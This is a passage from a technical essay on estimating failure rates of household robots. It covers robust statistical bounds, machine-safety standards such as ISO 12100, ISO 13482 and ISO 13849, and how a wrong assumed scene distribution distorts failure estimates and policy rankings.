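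A developer can also check whether the robot's conditions have shifted from the distribution its guarantee assumes. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) compares the robot's recent results with its PAC-Bayes bound. After n new runs, it subtracts a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the observed failure rate and reports a harmful shift if the result is still above the bound. With 1,000 runs and a test error rate δ of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The test could detect that a robot has started dropping things regularly, but not that its failure rate has risen from 2 to 20 in 10,000.

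The other complaint is that the bounds are too loose to use, and there is good evidence of this for rare failures. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) uses a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy that the worst case over a Wasserstein ball equals the ordinary probability of a larger failure region, which also includes scenes close to failure. In one example, the ball's radius is only 0.001, a scene consists of two normally distributed variables, and failures fill a wedge whose tip is a given distance from the average scene. The third column below gives the paper's estimates of the worst case, and the second follows from its definition of the wedge.

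| Distance to the nearest failure | Probability under P | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1.4 in 1,000 | 2.4 in 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.1 in a million | 23 in a million | 20 |
| 5 | 8.5 in a billion | 3,080 in a billion | 360 |

Making the robot safer lowers both columns, but the worst case falls much more slowly. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) also finds Wasserstein bounds conservative and shows that the worst-case tail shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on how thin P's tail is.

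The worst case is practical to compute. Ahn and colleagues developed a form of importance sampling for it, which in the last row cut the variance about 220,000-fold compared with plain sampling. However, their method requires a bell-curve base distribution and a convex failure region, meaning that every scene on a straight line between two failures is also a failure. Even a glass on a table violates the convexity condition, because it can fall off either side but stand safely in the middle.

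A loose bound can still be enough to make a decision. If a household accepts one broken glass in 100 tasks, a bound of 0.46% shows that the robot breaks glasses rarely enough, even if p is much lower. But 0.46% is too high for a harm as serious as scalding a child, so a tester has to assume more about the scenes or prevent the harm in all of them.

### Failure rates by scene type

Publishing a failure rate for each type of scene, as a tester can do under a declared distribution, avoids the radius altogether. If fₖ is the rate for type k and πₖ is a user's share of such scenes, then

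p = Σ πₖ fₖ.

The two rates for the glass robot form the smallest possible table. Users who know only a range for their shares can use the worst values in that range to get their own robust bound.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) has the beginnings of a larger table. It tests one policy on long household tasks in simulation, under disturbances of increasing severity.

| Condition | Mild | Medium | Severe |
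|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred camera image | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Robot starts from a shifted position | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |

The success rate without any disturbance was 73.8%. A guarantee covering all these conditions could not exceed 0%, because the policy never succeeds with severe blur. An owner who keeps the camera clean can ignore the blur result.

Averages over tasks can mislead such an owner. When the lighting changed, the average success rate hardly moved, but success rose on some tasks and fell on others. The table therefore needs separate rows for tasks that people do in different proportions. It also needs rows for changes during a run, such as somebody moving a cup while the robot reaches for it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests such changes separately from conditions that stay fixed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*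 (2026) adds that testers who cover only some combinations should say so and limit their claims to those combinations.

With twenty yes-or-no conditions, the table needs about a million rows to cover every combination. Showing that the failure rate in one row is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 rollouts without a failure, so the whole table would take more than 3 billion rollouts. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) reduces the rollouts needed to bound a policy's performance in one environment, but it doesn't reduce the number of rows.

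Users also rarely know how often conditions occur together. Suppose a different robot fails in 2% of scenes with only a glass near the edge, 0.1% with only a toddler in the room, 10% with both, and one in a million with neither. A family knows that a glass is near the edge in 1% of its scenes and a toddler is in the room in 5%. The failure probability is 2.5 in 10,000 if the two never coincide, and 10.4 in 10,000 if the toddler is present every time a glass is near the edge. Both figures are consistent with what the family knows, so it should use the higher one until somebody measures how often the two coincide.

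The table should also have a row for scenes that fit no other row, where the only safe entry is a failure rate of 100%. If a household puts 1 in 1,000 of its scenes in that row, its total rises by 10 in 10,000, which is five times the original estimate for the glass robot.

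## How safety standards assess risk without usage statistics

Engineers have made dangerous machines safe enough for homes without estimating P. A food processor won't start until the user locks its bowl and lid in place. Its designers didn't need to know how often people reach for a spinning blade, because they knew that somebody would and that the blade could take off a finger.

Safety standards for machinery turn this reasoning into a procedure in which engineers list the hazards, judge each one, reduce the risk by design, and judge again. There is a good case for applying it to household robots without waiting for statistics. A new kind of machine never has any, and if companies waited for accident data, customers would have to get hurt first. A hazard list can also include people who are missing from the data. For example, an engineer can list "toddler within reach" even if filters have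 removed every child from the household video.

Many design changes also reduce risk regardless of how often the danger arises. Suppose the moving part of a robot arm acts like a 2-kilogram weight. At 1.5 meters per second, it carries 2.25 joules of energy. At 0.25 meters per second, the usual limit for industrial robots under manual control, it carries about 0.06 joules, or 1/36 as much. Slowing the arm makes it safer for a toddler to walk into in any kitchen, whether this happens daily or once in ten years.

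### The ISO 12100 procedure

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the procedure in ISO 12100, its general standard for machine safety. The designer first defines the machine's limits, including who will use it, for what, in what space and for how many years. The designer then looks for hazards at every stage of the machine's life, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment, because a protective measure can create a new hazard.

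The designer has to look for ways to reduce risk in a fixed order. The first step is to change the machine itself, for example by using a weaker motor or a rounded gripper. The second is to add guards and protective devices, such as a sensor that stops the arm when somebody approaches. Warnings and instructions come last and can't replace the other two, so a company that could slow the arm down can't just print "keep away from children" in the manual.

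In ISO 12100, risk combines the severity of the possible harm with its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. With numbers for these three elements, an assessor could multiply them. Suppose a toddler is within reach of the arm for 5% of its working time, the arm makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours regardless of who is nearby, and the toddler fails to get out of the way nine times in ten. Then the rate of injury per working hour is

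0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.000045,

or about one injury in 22,000 hours. The 5% is a fact about the base distribution, and so is part of the 0.001, since the arm moves dangerously more often in some scenes than in others.

ISO 12100 doesn't require this multiplication. Assessors can use accident history and reliability data where they exist, but they usually assign each element to one of a few classes, such as "seldom" or "frequent" for exposure.

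Assessors also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behavior. The examples in ISO 12100 include carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, and the behavior of children. For a robot that clears tables, an assessor might add a child hanging from its arm or an adult throwing a dish towel over its cameras.

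Foreseeability is a yes-or-no judgment. The assessor decides whether each scene is likely enough to consider, without estimating its probability. It is far easier to agree that toddlers grab things than to agree on how often they do. But the list of foreseeable scenes can only contain what somebody thought of. The lamp cord looped around a pitcher, from the paper by Tsai and colleagues, would probably appear only under a heading as general as "the robot misjudges the situation".

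### ISO 13482 and household robots

The most relevant standard for a table-clearing robot is ISO 13482. The edition in force in mid-2026, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial and military robots, flying or floating robots, and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometers per hour.

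The requirements fall under 15 groups of hazards. Several could apply to any appliance, such as batteries, static electricity and noise. Others are specific to robots, including collisions, loss of balance, navigation errors, people's failure to notice the robot, and "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". According to the contents pages, robot motion takes up about eight pages and incorrect decisions about one, which suggests the committee had much more to specify about motion.

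The 2014 edition mainly concerns harm to people, but "where appropriate" it also covers domestic animals and property ("safety-related objects"). The manufacturer therefore has to decide in its assessment whether a sleeping cat or a wine glass counts. A cat almost certainly should count if people will leave the robot alone with it.

ISO 13482 also sets requirements for safety functions, the parts of the control system that control hazards. They include stopping the robot, keeping it out of certain spaces, limiting its speed and force, sensing people and obstacles, and keeping it stable. Another protects against singularities, arm positions near which a small hand movement can require a joint to move very fast. Each function must be reliable enough for the risk it controls, and the standard measures that reliability with levels from two general standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061.

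Designers lack some of the numbers they would want. When the 2014 edition came out, there were no complete, internationally recognized limits for how hard a robot may hit someone. ISO left more complete figures for children, older people and pregnant women to possible future editions. Its later limits for contact between robots and factory workers drew on pain tests with 100 healthy adults, so they are a poor guide to what a toddler's skull can withstand. In June 2026, ISO listed a new project on contact thresholds, ISO 15066-1, at its earliest stage.

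### The revision

A second edition of ISO 13482 has been in development for several years. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in the notice for its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), shows the main changes. It extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including those in shops and other businesses. It drops robots that carry people, leaves vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers to other standards, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, privacy and riding in elevators. The draft still covers autonomous decisions in about one page, although neural networks now make many of them.

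The draft limits its scope "primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions animals or property there. Under this scope, the glass near the table edge would matter mainly because somebody could step on the broken pieces. Most of the failures counted so far in this example would fall outside the standard, unless the glass landed on someone or contained hot tea.

The draft also has a binding 17-page annex on how reliable each safety function must be, and another annex that shows by example how to derive the required reliability level from a risk estimate. Standards for industrial robots have recently changed in a similar way. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, they used to require one level for nearly all safety functions and now list a default level for each.

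### A toddler on the risk graph

ISO 13849-1 includes a risk graph for choosing the performance level that a safety function needs. An assessor can apply it to a household robot whose arm could hit a toddler's head while the robot clears the table. The safety function detects a person within reach and stops the arm. To use the graph, the assessor answers three questions, each with two possible answers.

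Severity is S1 for an injury that normally heals and S2 for death or lasting injury. A blow to the head from a fast arm could cause lasting injury, so the assessor chooses S2.

Exposure is F1 if it is seldom or short, or F2 if it is frequent or long.

Avoidance is rated P1 if the person can escape the harm under certain conditions, or P2 if they can hardly escape it. A toddler may not recognize the danger and may reach for the arm, so P2 is the sensible choice.

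For S2 and P2, F1 gives performance level d and F2 gives level e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate at which the safety function may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Choosing "frequent" instead of "seldom" therefore makes the requirement ten times stricter. Level e usually requires two independent channels that can each stop the arm, with checks that catch nearly every fault in either one. These requirements add cost and can cause more nuisance stops.

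The graph requires only a rough estimate of exposure. The guidance in ISO 13849-1 allows class F1 if people are exposed for no more than 5% of the operating time and no more often than once every 15 minutes. An assessor who estimates exposure at 0.1% of the time when it is 1% still picks the right class, as long as the visits are far enough apart. A count from household robots could therefore be accurate enough to choose the class even with a lot of noise added for privacy.

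The toddler in the calculation above was within reach for 5% of the working time, which is exactly the one-twentieth limit. At 4% the assessor may choose F1, and at 6% the guidance points to F2. The second condition, on frequency, can rule out F1 even when the total exposure is short. A toddler who runs past for 20 seconds every ten minutes is exposed for only 3.3% of the time, but too often for F1.

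The guidance recommends averaging exposure over the total time the equipment is in use. In a factory, that usually means one machine in one place. A company that sells the same robot to many homes has to decide which homes to average over. Suppose 10% of its customers have a toddler, who is within reach for 20% of the robot's working time and comes close every five minutes. Averaged over all customers, a toddler is within reach for 2% of the time and comes close about once every 50 minutes, which gives F1 and level d. Averaged over only the homes with toddlers, exposure is F2 and the level is e.

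Averaging exposure over only the homes with toddlers is the better reading, since ISO 12100 requires designers to consider foreseeable users and bystanders, and the 2% average over all homes doesn't describe any actual child's exposure. But a company with a deadline has a reason to prefer the 2% figure. How often children and pets come within reach has to be measured, because the graph doesn't provide it.

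Usage statistics also matter for the probability of the hazardous event itself, because ISO 13849-1 allows a level one step lower if the assessor can justify that this probability is low.

| Exposure | Hazardous event not shown to be unlikely | Hazardous event justified as unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (F2) | e | d |
| Seldom (F1) | d | c |

The highest permitted failure rate is 30 times as high in the least strict cell as in the strictest. Accident records for similar machines would normally support the lower level, but household robots with arms have almost none, so a careful assessor chooses the middle column.

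Design changes can lower the required level further than either judgment can. If the company slows and pads the arm until it can cause only a minor bruise, severity falls to S1, and even frequent exposure with little chance of escape requires only level c. This is the best argument for changing the machine's design first, although a slow, padded arm can still spill hot tea on a child.

### What the hourly rates count

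In safety standards, a dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job, for example because a relay sticks or a sensor's output freezes. A rate of 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours is therefore a much narrower measure than the failure probability a tester wants for a household robot. Engineers calculate the rate from the expected lifetimes of the components, the number of channels, and the share of faults that the system detects.

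The policy can drop a glass, misunderstand a request or put a knife in the toy box while every safety function works. These mistakes do not add to the hourly rate. They fall under the hazard of incorrect autonomous decisions, for which the manufacturer needs other evidence, such as rollouts.

The difference matters most when a neural network performs part of the safety function. Suppose a camera and a network detect people near the arm. The electronics reach level e, with at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. But even with no broken components, the network fails to recognize 1 in 1,000 approaching toddlers, perhaps because they are crawling under a tablecloth. If a toddler approaches once per working hour, the arm fails to stop once in 1,000 hours on average, which is 10,000 times the limit for the electronics.

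ISO 13849-1 addresses design faults through requirements for how engineers specify, write and test safety software, but meeting them doesn't produce an estimate of how often the software will misread a scene. That estimate needs a set of scenes and their probabilities, so it again depends on P or some substitute for it.

Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards from a system that works as built but perceives or decides badly. It includes looking for unknown dangerous scenarios. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 refers designers to a technical specification on sensors that protect people, which partly overlaps with ISO 21448. However, a manufacturer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the network out of the safety function. For example, a limit on motor force works whether or not the robot recognizes what it is touching.

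### Legs, laws and other standards

In the graph, stopping the arm counts as safe, which is usually right for a robot bolted to a factory floor. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting power to a 30-kilogram humanoid such as NEO may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. If its center of mass drops by 0.7 meters, the fall releases about 200 joules, roughly ninety times the energy of the fast arm.

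ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers robots that need active control to keep their balance, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't apply to homes, for which it refers to ISO 13482. ISO 13482 has clauses on stability and power failure, but a household robot has to work around people whom a factory can keep out.

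A study group with more than 60 members has looked at humanoids more broadly. According to The Robot Report, the group's priorities are a classification of humanoids, measures and tests for stability, and guidelines for interaction with people. Its leader, Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM International, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that current standards overlook dynamic stability and untrained users. Research is also uneven. Most of the 121 studies that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity.

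In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It addresses both appliance hazards, such as fire and electric shock, and the hazards of a machine that moves among people. A robot could meet all of the standard's electrical requirements and still regularly break household objects such as glasses.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers must assess hazards under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable hazards from changes in a machine's behavior after sale. The regulation aims to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property, so it would still cover pets even if ISO 13482 dropped them from its scope. An outside body must assess certain machines that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for safety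 functions. It is less clear whether this requirement applies when a robot's network stops learning before sale.

The regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and companies may disagree about whether a humanoid that washes dishes counts as a household appliance. ISO evidently expects the regulation to matter, because the 2024 draft revision of ISO 13482 has an annex matching its clauses to the regulation's requirements. Once the EU formally recognizes such a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer's answer to the exposure question can therefore become part of its legal case for selling the robot.

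In early December 2026, China's industry ministry invited comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on the ethical design of humanoids and others on mechanical and electrical safety (Xinhua, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ethics standard would, for example, require users to confirm intimate physical contact. These are proposals to write standards, so the mechanical limits have not yet been set.

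### Fixed tests or the manufacturer's judgment

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves too much unspecified. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, an interview IEEE Spectrum published in May 2026, he argues that a robot and the people around it keep changing each other's behavior. For example, a person who sees the robot hesitate may reach past it, and the robot then has to react. Lee grants that ISO 13482 recognizes hazards such as unpredictable behavior, but he objects that it has no binding pass criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

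The revision does contain limits and tests, although the introduction to the interview puts the point more broadly and could suggest otherwise. The 2024 draft has a subclause on verification and validation for most hazards, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot, as well as the binding annex on safety functions. ISO has also published a technical report of safety tests for these robots, and a separate method for testing how service robots travel around people is in draft.

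Lee's narrower complaint is more convincing. Under ISO's report on test methods, the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. Two companies could therefore test similar robots around toddlers in different ways, or one might leave toddlers out. These choices depend on judgment, and some of the people making them will have limited experience of risk assessment. BSI, the British standards body, says a companion guide offers such users extra help.

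ISO defends the use of judgment on the grounds that risks vary with the robot, its purpose, and how people install and use it. A speed limit suited to an arm that lifts pans would needlessly slow one that folds towels. The robots are also changing faster than the standards, as the twelve years between editions suggest. A researcher who had kept a large mobile robot with an arm at home warned on the robotics blog Hizook against standardizing too early, because nobody yet knew which design features were necessary or sufficient for safety. If a test is introduced too early, companies across the industry may design robots to pass it instead of developing better designs.

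Lee replies, in effect, that waiting also locks in rules, because products and habits settle around the first companies' assumptions. He notes that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. He also rejects a narrower operating range as a solution, saying that children, visitors, pets and clutter are "the baseline" rather than "edge cases."

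Fixed tests are easiest to justify for dangers that engineers already understand and that a manufacturer has a reason to understate. A committee could require level e for any function that stops a dangerous arm near people, so that the company selling the robot no longer chooses between "seldom" and "frequent". Hazards that depend on how a person and a robot respond to each other are harder to test this way, because somebody has to choose the people, dummies or simulated people used in the test.

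Lee asks whose gait should set the baseline, and whether a robot passes can depend on that choice. Suppose a person detector misses 1 in 2,000 walking adults and 1 in 50 crawling toddlers, and a committee allows at most 1 miss in 1,000 approaches. If toddlers make up 1% of the test approaches, the detector misses about 0.7 in 1,000 and passes. If they make up 10%, it misses about 2.5 in 1,000 and fails. The committee could avoid choosing the mix by setting a separate limit of 1 in 1,000 for toddlers, but a laboratory would then need about 3,000 toddler approaches without a miss.

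## How far a wrong base distribution moves the estimate

Raising the toddlers' share of test approaches from 1% to 10% made the same person detector fail a test it had passed. People who use the approaches described so far disagree first about how much such choices matter. Those who test in generated homes or recorded scenes usually accept that their distribution is only roughly right, but think this is good enough, at least for ranking policies. Their critics reply that errors in the distribution carry over in full to an estimate of a rare failure.

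### Two gaps between a test and a home

A simulated test can be wrong because the simulator predicts the wrong outcome in a scene, or because scenes appear in the wrong proportions. Let S be the tester's distribution and f_sim(x) the simulated chance of failure in scene x, with P and f as the real counterparts. The total error is then

Σ S(x) f_sim(x) − Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ S(x) [f_sim(x) − f(x)] + Σ [S(x) − P(x)] f(x).

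The first sum on the right is the simulator's error, and the second is the error in the scene frequencies. Published checks of simulators mostly measure the first.

One of the best results comes from a world model, a neural network that predicts the video that a robot's actions would produce. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard of real-robot tests, on the same 90 sessions. For each session, the world model received the first camera image and the actions the policy had chosen, and generated the rest of the video. GPT-5 then classified each generated video as a success or a failure. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones and were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The predicted ranking matched the real one, except that it tied two policies that were one real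 success apart.

This is good evidence that the simulator's error can be small. It isn't evidence about how often scenes occur in homes, because every generated video started from a real first image. Suppose 9 of the 90 sessions had a glass near the edge. The real and predicted success rates would both give glass scenes a weight of 10%, so they would agree equally well whether such scenes made up 10% or 0.1% of those in homes. The actions also came from the real runs, so the study didn't test how the policies would react to generated images.

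*ProWorld* (2026) does test this, by letting the policy respond to each generated image. Across 12 pairs of policies and tasks, the correlation with real outcomes was 0.95. But the fitted line predicts a success rate of about 11% for a policy that never succeeds and 93% for one that always does, partly because world models can show a failed grasp as a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points with training aimed at such mistakes, though it measured the error against a physics simulator, not real robots.

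An error of a few percentage points hardly matters for a policy that fails half the time, but 2.4 points is 120 times the glass robot's entire failure probability. Badithela and colleagues ran too few paired real trials to correct errors that small. The calculations below assume a perfect simulator, because even that would leave the error in the scene frequencies.

### One batch of rollouts, three answers

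In the typical batch of 15,000 rollouts from the glass example, half the scenes had a glass near the edge, and 150 of those ended in failure. A tester can reuse this batch for any assumed share of glass scenes, π, by changing the weights. Each failure gets a weight of 2π, so the estimated failure rate is 0.02π.

| Assumed share of glass scenes | Failure probability, per 10,000 | Estimate from the batch | 95% interval |
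|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 | 17 to 23 |

Each interval extends about 16% on either side of its estimate, and no two of them overlap, although they all come from the same rollouts. The intervals include only sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeated the test with the same weights. If the true share is 0.1% and the tester assumes 1%, running 1.5 million rollouts would shrink the interval to about 1.97 to 2.05 in 10,000, while the true figure is 0.21 in 10,000.

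The critics are right about this robot. A tenfold error in the share causes a nearly tenfold error in the failure probability, because almost all failures happen in glass scenes. More generally, if the tester's share for one type of scene is off by δ, and the other scenes keep their usual proportions, the estimate is off by

δ × (f_type − f_rest),

where f_type is the failure rate in those scenes and f_rest the rate in all the others. If the robot failed in 2% of scenes with or without a glass, the share wouldn't matter at all. A roughly right distribution may therefore be good enough for a clumsy robot that fails everywhere. It is less likely to be enough for a reliable one, whose few remaining failures probably occur in unusual scenes.

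Even common failures can depend heavily on the scene. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six policies on simulated tabletop tasks, and all six succeeded at least 85% of the time from the standard starting positions. When they had to continue from the middle of a task that had gone off course, the best policy succeeded 64% of the time. A tester who always starts with a tidy scene will miss most of these failures.

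Small errors in the base distribution can also cause large errors in the estimate. Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, use an example with five normally distributed quantities, where failure means that their sum falls below a limit. They let each mean and each variance be wrong by up to 10%. With the best-guess values, the failure probability is 37 in a million. According to their formula, the true probability could be as low as 4 or as high as about 220 in a million if all ten errors push it in the same direction. When the limit is set so that the sum falls below it 6.5% of the time, the same errors give a range of only 3 to 12%.

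Merritt and colleagues expect this pattern for rare events in general. It would apply to the distance between a glass and the edge of a table, where a curve can fit most tables well and still be far off for glasses within 2 centimeters of the edge. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) derives limits on how far a wrong base distribution can move the estimate. The limits hold for all events above a chosen probability, so a tester could calculate them before knowing how the robot fails.

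### Intervals that include the error in the data

A tester who has estimated the distribution from data can at least widen the interval to account for the limited data. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, do this with the bootstrap. They resample the data, refit the distribution, and reweight the existing rollouts to match the new fit, so they need no new rollouts. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval.

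The test case is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations, about 2.9 in 10 million. The tester has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from data. Both intervals below are supposed to contain the true probability 95% of the time.

| Data points | Sampling error only: contains the truth | With error in the data: contains the truth | Ratio of average widths |
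|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 161 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 8 |

With 100 data points, the usual interval missed the true value 98% of the time. Even with 10,000, it missed four times in five.

The same team then applied the method to 12,304 recorded lane changes at highway speed. Allowing for error in the data raised the upper limit on the crash rate by about half, and simulating more lane changes didn't bring it back down. The increase would be much larger for homes, where testers have far less data.

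Even the wider interval is reliable only if the data are representative and the tester has fitted the right kind of curve. If a company has deleted footage of toddlers, for example, resampling the remaining footage can't make up for the missing scenes.

### Whether rankings survive

Developers who concede that their failure rates are unreliable often rely on rankings instead, which are enough for choosing between two policies. Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) take this position in *YUBI-Real2Sim*. They rebuilt three robot workspaces in simulation from video and compared two policies on each of three tasks. The same policy won in simulation and in the real trials in eight of nine comparisons, although the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In this simulator, an object sticks to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so its rankings can't show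 which policy is more likely to let a glass slip.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar result for eight policies. The world model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Both studies used matching scenes for the real and simulated runs, so they show that rankings can stay accurate despite errors in the simulator, but not what happens when the mix of scenes is wrong.

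*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Nvidia, changes the mix of scenes and tasks by letting real robots work without anyone resetting the table. One AI model generates a task based on the objects present, the policy attempts it, and another model grades the video. Each new task starts with the objects where the last attempt left them. Five policies each made 350 attempts, and the team compared the results with up to 40 conventional trials per policy. The overall scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.94.

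The success rates differed greatly, however. The best policy succeeded in 13% of the invented tasks and 32% of the conventional ones. The two weakest policies on the invented tasks were MolmoAct2, at 2.6%, and GR00T N1.6, at 0.6%. Their order reversed in the conventional trials, where GR00T N1.6 succeeded 12.5% of the time and MolmoAct2 5%. That is only about five successes against two, so the reversal could be chance.

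A wrong base distribution can also reverse the ranking of two policies, even with no sampling error and a perfect simulator. Suppose the glass robot's policy fails in 2% of glass scenes and one in a million other scenes, while a second policy fails in 0.5% of glass scenes and one in 10,000 other scenes.

| Share of glass scenes | First policy, failures per 10,000 | Second policy, failures per 10,000 | Better policy |
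|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.21 | 1.05 | First |
| 0.66% | 1.3 | 1.3 | Equal |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.5 | Second |
| 10% | 20 | 5.9 | Second |

A tester who assumes 1% when the true share is 0.1% would release the second policy, which fails five times as often as the first in ordinary use.

The difference between two policies is

p₁ − p₂ = Σ P(x) [f₁(x) − f₂(x)].

If one policy is at least as good as the other in every type of scene, the terms in brackets never have opposite signs, and no base distribution can reverse the ranking. This holds only if the scene types are narrow enough that the same policy is at least as good throughout each type. A policy that is better with glasses on average may be worse with thin crystal, so the ranking could still reverse in a home with a lot of crystal. If each policy is better in some types of scene, the ranking depends on the base distribution.

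In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four policies in simulation with clean camera images and with four levels of disturbance, such as noise, changes in brightness and blocked patches. The policy π0.5 had the highest success rate at every level except possibly the most severe, so its lead doesn't depend on how often the milder disturbances occur. OpenVLA beat a related policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on clean images but lost to it on disturbed ones, so which of the two does better overall depends on how often images are disturbed. The disturbances weren't quite equal for all policies, because the software applied them at different stages of image processing.

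Developers can look for reversals in how policies rank without knowing how often each scene occurs. Sandhu and colleagues used each policy's record with particular actions, skills and objects to predict how three policies would rank on ten new tasks. In 240 real rollouts, 96% of the pairwise predictions were correct, including predictions of where the order would reverse.

*AnyRank* (2026) points out that close rankings can also flip by chance when one policy gets a few more successes. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), the real trials could rank two policies with confidence on only two of five tasks. The simulations matched the real ranking on one of those tasks and gave a different ranking on the other. More rollouts can fix ranking errors caused by chance, but they can't show whether the share of glass scenes is above or below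 0.66%.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) does not combine its measures into one score, on the grounds that there is no objective way to weight, for example, success on ordinary tasks against the speed of the policy. That is a fair reason when the weights depend on what a buyer values. But the weights for different scenes describe how people use the robot, so someone could in principle measure them.

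### Which measurements would help most

Choosing between the two policies takes less data than estimating the failure probability of either. The tester only has to find out whether the share of glass scenes is above or below 0.66%. If the true share is 1%, about 3,300 independent observations would typically be enough for the 95% interval to exclude 0.66%, while measuring the share to within 10% of its true value takes about 10,000.

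Existing rollouts can show which features of a scene deserve this effort. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, change the distribution of one input at a time and multiply each recorded failure by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This gives the failure probability under the changed distribution, again without new runs. In their example, a river floods an industrial site with a probability of about 8.6 in 10,000. Shifting the average flow or the friction of the riverbed changed this probability a great deal, but shifting the riverbed's height had little effect. An engineer should therefore measure the flow and the friction first.

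The method has two important limits for a kitchen. It can't add scenes that nobody ran. It also treats the inputs as independent, so it would not show how much the estimate depends on whether a glass and a toddler occur together.

For the original glass robot, suppose the tester's figure for the share of glass scenes comes from visiting 100 homes 100 times each, which gives an error of 45%. The 150 failures in the batch give the robot's failure rate in those scenes with an error of 8%. The two errors combine to

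√(0.45² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.46.

Ten times as many rollouts with a glass would reduce the combined error only from 46% to 45%, while ten times as many homes would reduce it to 16%.

More rollouts without a glass are still worth running before visiting homes. The batch has 7,500 of them with no failures, which shows that the failure rate in such scenes is below about 4 in 10,000. A rate that high would triple the total failure rate. If 300,000 such rollouts produced no failures, the limit would fall to 1 in 100,000, about 5% of the total. After that, the tester would learn much more from visiting homes than from running the simulator.

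## Whether the behavior of people, children and pets can be sampled

People who test household robots also disagree about whether they can sample behavior at all, because behavior takes much longer to observe than objects do. It would take months to see how a toddler treats a robot that clears the table, for example, but only seconds to count the glasses on it. Optimists think surveys, video and simulation are enough to build a usable model. Sceptics reply that the behavior that matters is rare, that companies cut much of it from their video, and that it changes once a robot is in the room.

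A tester can check these claims separately by building the model in layers:

The probability of a person's, child's or pet's behavior can be written as a product in which each factor is conditioned on the earlier ones, and the reaction is also conditioned on the robot's motion: P(behavior) = P(household) × P(schedule | household) × P(position | household, schedule) × P(action | all of these) × P(reaction | all of these, the robot's motion).

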